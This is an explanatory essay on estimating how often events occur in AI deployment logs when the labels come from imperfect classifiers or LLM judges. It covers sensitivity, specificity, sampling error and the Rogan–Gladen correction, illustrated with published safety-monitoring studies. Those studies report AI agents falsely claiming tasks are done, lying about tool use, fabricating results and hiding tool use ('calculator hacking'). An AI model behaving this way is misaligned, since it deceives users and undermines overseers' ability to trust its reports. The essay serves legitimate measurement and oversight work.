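# Estimating how often an event occurs in AI deployment logs from a classifier's labels

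## What is counted, and why a classifier's count is not the number of events

A deployment log records the messages users send to an AI system and the replies they get. For an agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools), it also records the commands the agent ran and their results. Developers use these logs to learn how often something happens in real use, such as how many coding sessions ended with the agent reporting that it had finished a job when it had not. Nobody can read millions of sessions, so developers run a classifier, a program that labels each item yes or no. Today the classifier is often a language model with a written instruction, which the literature calls a judge or a grader. Classifiers make mistakes, so the number of yes labels can be far from the number of times the event happened. Estimating the true number from such labels is an old problem.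 Epidemiologists faced it with imperfect screening tests and survey statisticians with costly measurements, and both had working methods by the 1970s.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with a language model as the grader. One behaviour it tracked is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4 the rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The paper says that all its rates are outputs of a fixed grading procedure that may be imperfect, so 35.2 is the rate at which the grader returned yes.

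### Records and rates

A record is the unit that gets one label. It can be a turn (one user message and the reply to it), a whole conversation, an agent session, or a user-week (everything one person did in a week). The grader used by Williams and colleagues labels only the last reply in each conversation, so their rates are per turn, although they refer to conversations.

The same labels give different rates depending on whether each record is a turn or a conversation. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, had people read 400 real conversations from 2023, each exactly two turns long, and mark every reply that was false or inconsistent. They marked the replies in 251 of the 800 turns (31.4%), and 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%) had at least one marked reply. Both replies were marked in 88 conversations, and only one was marked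 in 75. With longer conversations, the gap between the two rates would normally be wider, because each additional turn is another chance for the conversation to count.

Rates per user can differ even more from rates per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages, so reading the user figure as a share of messages would overstate that share by a factor of five. The figures on suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are not directly comparable because the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

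Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the events are distributed across users, which the published percentages don't show. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) attempts a conversion anyway, scaling OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users up to a monthly number of conversations. It notes that the result could be too low, because one user may have several such conversations, or too high, because a conversation that runs past the end of a week may be counted twice.

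Which of these units is right depends on the question. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that went to content breaking a policy. It treats the share of daily users who saw at least one such item as a separate metric, which requires combining data by user. Someone who wants to know how many people were exposed needs the user metric, while someone planning a review queue needs a count of conversations or items. The unit also affects the uncertainty of the estimate, because records from the same user tend to resemble each other.

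### Events, scores and flags

The event is the behaviour or content being counted, as specified in a written definition. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies false success, in which an agent says a task is complete but the state of the system shows that it is not. For example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it.

The total is the number of records that contain the event, and the rate is the total divided by all records. Among 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, Advani counts 616 false successes, a rate of 6.2%. Advani reports 36%, which is the total divided by the 1,730 runs in which the agent failed. Both rates are legitimate, but a reader who sees "36%" without its denominator will probably take it for the share of all runs. The total also depends on how the event is defined. In a further 361 failed runs, the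 agent's closing message matched the text patterns for both a claim of success and an admission of failure, or for neither. A looser definition that included these ambiguous runs would raise the total to 977. Someone has to write down the definition before the counting starts, because no estimator can settle whether such runs should count.

A flag is a classifier's yes-label on a record. Many classifiers first produce a score, such as 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then use a threshold to turn scores into flags. A session scoring 0.83 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

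The count can depend on which output is treated as the flag. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a food-ordering agent with a built-in language-model judge, using script-generated conversations. Across 220 of these conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. The automatic pass/fail gate failed none of the 220 conversations, because it reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. The same run therefore gives either 125 flags or zero. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate also failed none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

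A human finding of that kind is a reference label, which is the label treated as correct, usually because a person read the record. For example, a clinician gives a chat a reference label by reading it and marking it as showing suicidal intent. Not all reference labels come from people. Advani took the failures from the database and the claims of success from text patterns, then checked 200 of the failed runs by hand and found 91.5% agreement. So reference labels also contain errors, but the definitions below treat them as true.

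### The worked population

Suppose a log holds 1,000,000 agent sessions, and in 1,000 of them the agent claimed to have finished a task it had not finished. The true rate is 0.1%. In practice nobody would know this rate, but we assume it here so that we can compare each method's estimate with it.

The classifier in the example has a sensitivity, which many papers call recall, of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the sessions with the event, or 800 of the 1,000. Its specificity is 99.8%, meaning that it leaves unflagged 99.8% of the sessions without the event, or 997,002 of the 999,000. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, here 0.2%, so the classifier wrongly flags 1,998 sessions.

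| | Event | No event | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,998 | 2,798 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 997,002 | 997,202 |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The raw count is 2,798, or 2.8 times the true number of events. Precision, the share of flagged records that contain the event, is 800 out of 2,798, or 28.6%. Yet the classifier's accuracy, the share of all its labels that are correct, is 99.78%. Accuracy is close to useless for rare events, because a program that never flagged anything would score slightly higher, at 99.9%.

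The 80% and 99.8% are assumptions, and they are optimistic for this event. Advani tried five language-model judges with five styles of prompt on the customer-service runs, and none got above an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, so random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier in the worked example would reach 0.90 if its flags were treated as a two-valued score. Advani's small purpose-trained text classifiers reached 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data.

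### Where the flags come from

The table generalises to any log. Write N for the number of records and θ for the true rate. Then θN records contain the event, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − θ)N records do not contain it, and the classifier flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Every flag comes from one group or the other. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

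flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

In the example population, the fraction flagged is 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.002 × 0.999 = 0.0008 + 0.001998 = 0.002798, or 2,798 flags per million.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this equation the "classical misclassification relationship", and Dobi and colleagues start from the same equation in different notation. It holds exactly, by arithmetic, if the two error rates are the classifier's actual error rates on this log. Using error rates measured on other records requires assuming that they also apply to this log.

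The second term causes the problem when events are rare. As the true rate falls towards zero, so does the first term, while the second approaches the false-positive rate. If none of the million sessions contained an event, the classifier in the worked example would still flag 2,000 of them. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

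A better classifier can give a worse count. If the sensitivity rises from 80% to 100% and the false positives stay the same, the raw count rises to 2,998, which is further from the true number of events than before. This happens because the 200 missed events had offset a little of the overcount. Halving the false-positive rate instead lowers the raw count to 1,799.

At higher true rates the error changes direction. Missed events and false flags cancel when (1 − sensitivity) × θ equals the false-positive rate × (1 − θ), which happens at

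θ = false-positive rate ÷ (false-positive rate + 1 − sensitivity)

The worked classifier's false positives and misses cancel on average when the true rate is 0.002 ÷ 0.202, or just under 1%. It overcounts below that rate and undercounts above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through a much cruder judge, with a false-positive rate of 30% and a miss rate of 10%, whose errors cancel at a true rate of 75%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes that the flagged rate is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. The rate at which the errors cancel is an exception, but not a useful one, because recognizing that a log has that rate requires already knowing the true rate.

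A classifier can miss every event. The gate that Zhang and colleagues studied had a sensitivity of about zero for the defects that mattered and raised no false flags, so both terms of the equation came out at zero.

Sensitivity divided by precision gives the ratio of flags to events. The worked population has 800 ÷ 0.286 flags and 800 ÷ 0.80 events, so there are 2.8 times as many flags as events. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) gives both figures for a classifier in actual use. Its researchers sorted conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into "Asking", "Doing" and "Expressing", and checked the labels against 194 conversations that people had labelled by hand. For "Expressing", the sensitivity was 0.78 and the precision 0.35, so the classifier returned that label about 2.2 times as often as the human labellers did. The paper reports the resulting share as a "noisy upper bound",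 which seems fair, although the factor of 2.2 is rather uncertain because it comes from only 194 conversations across three classes.

A bigger log does not fix this. With ten million sessions and the same rates, the classifier would return 27,980 flags for 10,000 events, still about 2.8 times the true count.

### Reviewing a random sample instead

The other simple method ignores the classifier. Reviewers draw some records at random, read them, and scale up what they find. This works if the draw is a probability sample, meaning that every record has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, called its inclusion probability. Drawing 2,000 of the million sessions uniformly at random gives each session an inclusion probability of 0.2%. A folder of sessions that users complained about is not a probability sample, because nobody knows how likely each session was to end up in it.

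If reviewers find k events in n records, the estimated total is N × k ÷ n. With 2,000 reviews, each event they find adds 500 to the estimate. Over many repeated samples, they find two events on average, so the estimates average the correct total of 1,000. But the estimate from a single sample can be far off. There is about a 13.5% chance that reviewers find no events, which makes the estimate zero, and about a 14% chance that they find four or more, which makes it at least 2,000.

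The standard error puts a number on that scatter. It is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. A randomly drawn record counts as 1 with probability θ and as 0 otherwise, which has a variance of θ(1 − θ). Averaging over n records divides the variance by n, and scaling up to the log multiplies the standard error by N:

standard error of the total = N × √(θ(1 − θ) ÷ n)

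With N = 1,000,000, θ = 0.001 and n = 2,000 the result is about 707, on a true total of 1,000.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range, using a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The common method is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which Dobi and colleagues do for daily figures based on 10,000 to 100,000 labels. For the sample of 2,000, this gives 1,000 ± 1,385 sessions, a range that starts at minus 385. A total can't be negative, which suggests that the method doesn't suit a sample with only two events.

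*Beyond Simulations* (2026) is a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians looked for failures that the automatic systems had missed by reading a plain random sample of 600 conversations, chosen without regard to what those systems had flagged. The paper rightly gives no point estimate, only an upper bound of 3 ÷ n, the standard 95% bound for a sample in which no event turned up. For 600 conversations the bound is 0.5%. In a log of a million records, that bound would allow up to 5,000 events.

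The standard error falls slowly as reviews are added. Reducing it to 100, or 10% of the total, takes 99,900 reviews by the formula. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, sets out the survey statistician's view, in which the log is a fixed list and the only randomness is in which records the reviewers draw. The variance is then multiplied by (1 − n ÷ N), because records already read add no uncertainty. This factor barely changes the standard error of 707 and lowers the requirement to about 90,800 reviews, which would still take more than 7,500 hours at five minutes a session. The requirement is large because precision depends on the number of events found. For rare events, the standard error as a share of the total is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events expected in the sample, or 71% for two events and 10% for a hundred.

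Mozer writes that human labels alone are unbiased but imprecise when there are few of them, while machine predictions alone are precise but possibly biased. In the worked population, the raw count uses a million labels and is off by 1,798 every time. The estimate from 2,000 reviews is typically off by about 707, though the estimate itself is sometimes zero.

Practitioners can handle the difference between a classifier's count and the number of events in four ways. They can report the classifier's rate uncorrected and say that it is the classifier's rate. They can correct it using sensitivity and specificity measured on a calibration set, whose records have both a flag and a reference label. They can correct it by combining the flags with reviews of a random sample from the log itself. Or, when there are too few reviews for a meaningful estimate, they can give a bound. The best choice depends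 mostly on how rare the event is and on whether error rates measured on one set of records still hold for the log being counted.

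## Reporting the classifier's rate as the measurement

The argument for publishing the flagged rate uncorrected is that the rate is itself a measurement. It is the share of traffic that a grader with a fixed prompt labels "yes", and that share is well defined even if some of those labels are wrong.

Human reviewers can disagree about many of the events developers care about. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If experts disagree that often, the "true" rate depends on which experts read the records. A grader prompt is at least a definition that other people can read and run. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) published theirs in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

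A classifier can also read far more than people can. At a flagged rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a sample of 700,000 turns gives a standard error of about 2.2 per 100,000. If reviewers read 2,000 turns instead, the standard error would be about 42 per 100,000, which is larger than the rate itself. Using a classifier also means that nobody has to read users' private conversations. And because the procedure is fixed, a developer can run it again next month, or forecast its result and later check the forecast.

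### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

Williams and colleagues built a forecasting method, deployment simulation, on rates of this kind. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message (the prefix), and discard the rest. The unreleased candidate model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for previously untracked kinds of misbehaviour. The team then freezes one grader prompt per category, and the forecast for each category is the share of simulated replies that its grader flags. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model.

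The graders are all GPT-5 Thinking with different prompts. They cover eleven categories of disallowed content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool call. For misaligned behaviour, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before replying. The 1.3 million conversations come from a subset of ChatGPT traffic that excludes business, API and coding use. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

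The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. The team did not make these final forecasts entirely before release.

Some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flags per 100,000 turns:

| Category | Forecast | GPT-5.2's rate | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
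|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Voicing awareness of being evaluated | 2.7 | 10.3 | 2.2 |

Across 60 pairs (20 categories in three releases), the logarithms of the forecast and realised rates have a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easy to get here, because the realised GPT-5.4 rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and any forecast that puts the common categories above the rare ones will correlate well with them. The paper's 20 published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

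Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's standard test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a disallowed-content rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the test set's six failures were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe reply to any test prompt, so the test set showed no change. Across changes of every size, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

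The simulation did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay where it was. To compare the two, the study scored each forecast by how improbable it made the later count:

score = −[k × log p + (n − k) × log(1 − p)] ÷ n

Here p is the forecast rate, k the number of flags in the later traffic and n the number of replies graded, and a lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. In 66% of the combinations, the result favoured the simulation at least as much as the actual result did (a p-value of 0.66), so there is no evidence of an overall gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the direction results (92% against 54%) but not this comparison.

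The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than last period's rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. For lying about tools, the rate more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. But a developer does not know in advance which categories will change that much, and for those that don't, last period's rate is usually the better forecast.

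A copying error affected this result. In the registered analysis the average score favoured the simulation, with p = 0.20. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and the correction tipped the average the other way. I would count that in favour of fixed, registered procedures, since the

 registered figures gave readers something to check the published ones against.

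### Zero counts, and where the forecast error comes from

Some categories are so rare that a sample may contain no flags at all. A forecast of zero breaks the scoring rule, which takes its logarithm, and makes ratios between rates infinite. The study therefore uses Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a flag and one record to every count:

smoothed rate = (flags + ½) ÷ (records + 1)

In Bayesian terms, this is the posterior mean under a Beta(½, ½) prior, a weak assumption that counts as much as half a flagged record and half an unflagged one. With no flags in a sample of 200,000 replies, the estimated rate is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. With 70 flags, it rises only from 35.0 to 35.25. Smoothing helps with small counts but doesn't correct for mislabelled records.

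The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of 3.2. To locate errors like this one, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic. That splits the error in two:

forecast ÷ realised rate = (forecast ÷ own-traffic simulation) × (own-traffic simulation ÷ realised rate)

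The first factor is the prefix error, which comes only from differences between the conversations, because the same model replies in the same simulated environment both times. The second is the environment error, which comes from differences between simulated and real conditions, such as how the browser tool behaves, when the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The two errors can cancel. If the older prefixes doubled a rate and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

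Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that its sampling pipeline differed from the one used in production, and it has since fixed the sampling pipeline.

Simulated tool replies are harder to fix, because a real reply depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had a language model simulate the tools' replies. A second model, asked to pick the real continuation, at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the first model had the original session, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network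 services.

### Rates published from user traffic

Developers have also published classifier rates as plain descriptions of how people use their products. The two sets of figures most relevant to users' wellbeing came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pinterest similarly used classifier rates for its figures on policy-breaking content.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Sharma and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
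| Record | A user active in a given week; separately, a message | A conversation |
| Classifier | An unnamed detection system based on written definitions | Claude Haiku 4.5 as a screen, then Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Validation | Outside experts reviewed the definitions; no error rates for the prevalence figures | Comparison with human labels |
| Correction for classifier error | None stated | None stated |
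| Interval | None | 95%, for sampling error only |

OpenAI presents its figures as an initial analysis that may change materially. It acknowledges that its system tolerates some false positives but does not say how many. Because of rounding alone, the reported 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives detailed scores from language-model graders, but on deliberately difficult test cases. Those scores cannot validate the prevalence figures because they measure how well ChatGPT replies, and ChatGPT's error rates on those cases are not representative of ordinary traffic.

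Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Haiku first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Opus then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe form was reality distortion, such as Claude confirming a delusion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

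The validation is better than OpenAI's, but it does not show how accurate the severe rates are. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, and a moderate conversation that Opus rated as severe would count as within one level. Moderate reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus rated 5% of those conversations as severe, the errors would make up more than a quarter of the published severe rate.

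The intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small proportions because its lower limit is never negative. With 1.5 million conversations, the intervals are narrow, about 0.072% to 0.080% for severe reality distortion. But the Haiku screen keeps only "almost 90%" of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. If it keeps the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion, correcting for the missed ones would raise the estimate from 0.076% to at least 0.084%, which is above the interval.

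The study also found false positives from its classifier for "authority projection", in which users treat Claude as a master or guru. Among the 539 conversations the classifier rated moderate or severe, the second most common pattern was users demanding that Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues attributed these errors to the classifier's imperfections.

None of this matters much if readers take 0.076% as the rate at which Opus, after a Haiku screen, returns "severe". But the paper also estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe reality distortion. That is a claim about events, so it holds only if the false positives and the misses happen to cancel out.

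### What a successful forecast leaves untested

The split into prefix and environment error leaves out the grader's error. The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so its mistakes affect both sides of the comparison. If neither log contained any events, the classifier in the worked example would still falsely flag 0.2% of replies in both, and the forecast would look perfect.

In the OpenAI study, for example, Williams and colleagues checked the realism of simulated conversations by asking GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was ordinary traffic or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, although none of them was, and 5.12% of the simulated ones. The close match served the study's purpose, because it means that the simulated conversations resemble real ones. But 5.38% would be wrong as an estimate of how much real traffic consists of evaluations,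 because every positive was false. The simulated rate of 5.12% would not have revealed this error, because it only predicted how often GPT-5.2 would apply the label to real traffic.

The correlation of 0.91 has the same weakness. Each category has its own grader prompt and so its own false-positive rate. If those rates differed widely across categories and stayed fixed, they alone would produce a strong correlation. The team reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, which is somewhat reassuring, but the study does not report their sensitivity or specificity.

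If a classifier's false-positive rate stays constant, it can't be higher than the lowest flagged rate the classifier has returned, apart from sampling noise, because the flagged rate includes the false positives. The extremism grader flagged 0.1 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.4. If its false-positive rate was the same both times, nearly all of the GPT-5.4 flags were correct.

This argument establishes much less when the rate never drops. OpenAI's grader flagged misrepresentation of work completion, which is close to the event in the worked example, at rates of 256 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, 281 in the simulation and 259 for GPT-5.4. The classifier in the worked example flags 280 sessions per 100,000 when only 100 per 100,000 contain the event. OpenAI's grader may be far more accurate, but its stable rate is not evidence either way.

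A low flagged rate also doesn't limit how many cases the classifier misses. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, found none, and concluded that no new kind occurs more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 20 cases on average and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion therefore depends on the audit never overlooking a kind of misbehaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for that assumption is one retrospective success, with calculator hacking, and Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited.

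### Constant error and trends

People often defend an imperfect classifier by saying that its errors are the same every month and therefore cancel when one month is compared with another. They do cancel in one special case. If the classifier misses events but never raises a false flag, the flagged rate is a fixed fraction of the true rate, and a doubling of events doubles the flags. With false positives, this fails. The equation for the flagged rate can be rearranged as

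flagged rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate

where J, known as Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the worked classifier it is 0.80 + 0.998 − 1 = 0.798. The false-positive rate is a floor that stays put while the true rate moves.

If the events in the population in the worked example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, the flags would rise by only 29%, from 2,798 to 3,596. If a developer eliminated the events entirely, the flags would fall by 29%, to 2,000, and a reader of the chart would conclude that most of the problem remained. If the events increased tenfold, the flags would increase to about 3.6 times their original number.

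For rare events, the percentage change in flags is approximately the percentage change in events multiplied by the classifier's initial precision. Precision in the example population is 28.6%, so if events double, flags rise by only about 29%. Making the classifier more sensitive helps only a little. With sensitivity raised from 80% to 100%, flags would rise by 33%, whereas with the false-positive rate cut from 0.2% to 0.02%, they would rise by 80%.

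This affects how OpenAI's study sorts its results. With the classifier in the worked example, a true doubling would appear as a change by a factor of 1.29, below the study's threshold of 1.5 for a large change. Some categories in its "little changed" group could therefore have changed a good deal, but nobody can tell which ones without the graders' error rates.

A published trend can also overstate the real change when the kinds of conversations in the records change. Anthropic reports that moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had left feedback. If the classifier's error rates stayed constant, the true proportional rise in those conversations would be larger than the reported one. But Anthropic notes that different users may have started leaving feedback, or that users may have had fewer basic failures to complain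 about. Either could produce a rise without any change in ordinary traffic.

### Rankings and alarms

Someone who only wants to know whether events are becoming more common may not need the true rate. As long as J is positive and the error rates stay constant, the expected flagged rate rises with the true rate, so it ranks months or model versions correctly. The classifier's count also works much better as an alarm than manual review of a small random sample, because it has more statistical power. If the number of events in the worked example doubles, the classifier produces 798 more flags, about ten times the standard error of the difference between two logs of a million records. Reviewers who read 2,000 random sessions from each log would expect to find two events in the first and four in the second, a difference they could not distinguish from chance.

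Rankings between categories are less safe, because each category has its own classifier. If a second kind of event occurs 2,000 times per million records, and its classifier has the same 80% sensitivity but a false-positive rate of only 0.01%, it gets about 1,700 flags. The event in the worked population is half as common but gets 2,798 flags. A team that set its priorities by flag counts would work on the less common event first.

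Alarms also have to allow for ordinary variation in the traffic, because an alarm that went off at every statistically significant change would go off constantly. In OpenAI's data, the typical category's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between models, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) account for some unknown part of the weekly variation.

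The classifier's error rates can also change. If the worked classifier's specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.72%, the flags would rise to about 3,596 with no additional events. A doubling of events would produce the same increase, so the count alone can't show which happened. If events have doubled, about 44 of every 100 flagged sessions will contain the event, compared with about 22 if specificity has fallen. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen flags would usually be enough to tell the difference, and takes a little over eight hours at five minutes a session.

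## Correcting the count with the classifier's sensitivity and specificity

A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can subtract the expected false flags from the count and then scale up for the events the classifier missed. The equation from the previous section, flagged rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate, rearranges into

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave this correction.

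In the worked population, a false-positive rate of 0.2% predicts 2,000 false flags per million records. Subtracting them from 2,798 leaves 798, and dividing by 0.798 gives 1,000, the true total. (Only 1,998 flags are actually false, because 1,000 of the records contain the event. Dividing by J instead of by the sensitivity makes up the difference.)

If J is zero, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that a classifier with a J of zero flags records with and without the event equally often, so its flags carry no information about the true rate.

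### What the calibration set can contain

The method's main advantage is that the calibration set can have a different share of events from the log, because the team measures sensitivity and specificity on separate groups of records. The two events expected in a random sample of 2,000 sessions are far too few to measure sensitivity, but a team can instead collect a hundred events from bug reports or staged tasks and measure it on those.

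The team can also keep using the set when the true rate changes. Suppose the events in the worked population double to 2,000, which raises the number of flags to 3,596. The correction gives (3,596 − 2,000) ÷ 0.798 = 2,000, the true count. Correcting the count with last month's precision (28.6%) and last month's share of events among unflagged records (0.02%) instead gives about 1,228, which is too low because both shares change when the true rate changes.

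*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, tested this in a simulation that held the true rate in the measured data at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct on average, but the three other estimators that used the calibration set became biased as the difference between the two rates grew.

The correction assumes that the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the log. The simulation satisfied this assumption by design. Lee and colleagues note that with real records, a judge's labels may also depend on the length or style of a response, and its error rates then depend on which records were chosen. Fiedler shows that using one calibration set for several models is even riskier.

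### Why specificity matters most

Small mistakes about specificity change the answer a great deal when events are rare:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% (both correct) | 1,000 |
| 80% | 99.75% | 374 |
| 80% | 99.85% | 1,626 |
| 70% | 99.8% | 1,143 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 889 |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity changes the expected number of false flags by 500, which changes the estimate by about 626. An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 150.

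Specificity errors like these are common. If reviewers label 2,000 records that don't contain the event, they should expect the classifier to have flagged four of them. Finding five gives a specificity of 99.75%, and finding three gives 99.85%. A difference of one flagged record changes the estimated total by more than 600.

The standard error follows from the delta method, which approximates an estimator by a straight line near the true values. Change one input slightly and see how fast the estimate moves (the slope). Square the slope, multiply it by that input's variance, and add up the results for all the inputs. The addition works if the errors in the inputs are independent, as they are when the calibration set and the log are separate samples. Write F for the flagged rate, Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and θ for the true rate. The estimator is (F + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1), and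 its slopes are

- for the flagged rate, 1 ÷ J
- for specificity, (1 − θ) ÷ J
- for sensitivity, −θ ÷ J

Each input is a proportion, so its variance has the same form as that of the rate in a random sample. With N records in the log, m₀ labelled non-events and m₁ labelled events, this gives

variance of the estimated rate = [F(1 − F) ÷ N + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Edwards and colleagues trace this formula to the 1978 paper. For the worked population, the three terms contribute the following:

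| Input | Records behind it | Standard error it would cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 1,000,000 in the log | 66 events |
| Specificity | 2,000 labelled non-events | 1,251 events |
| Sensitivity | 100 labelled events | 50 events |

Together, the uncertainties in sensitivity and specificity give the corrected count a standard error of about 1,250, when the true total is 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from specificity, because a small error in specificity shifts the count 999 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity. Specificity applies to the records without the event, and the log has 999 of those for every record with it.

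The same thing happens in medicine. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3%, were positive. They estimated the test's specificity from 32 uninfected people in another study, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and uncertainty in the specificity accounted for about four-fifths of the variance. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and −1.0% if two had.

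Dividing by J² increases the variance most when the classifier is poor. In the worked example, the classifier's J of 0.798 multiplies the variance by about 1.6. When Fiedler had Mistral Large grade biology answers written by the model Gemma 3, J was 0.094, which would multiply the variance by 113. The resulting intervals for Gemma 3's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

### The price of a labelled non-event

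Reducing specificity's contribution to the standard error to 100 takes about 313,000 labelled non-events. The total standard error would still be about 130, because the flagged rate and the sensitivity also contribute. Reviewing a plain random sample gives a standard error of 100 with 99,900 reviews.

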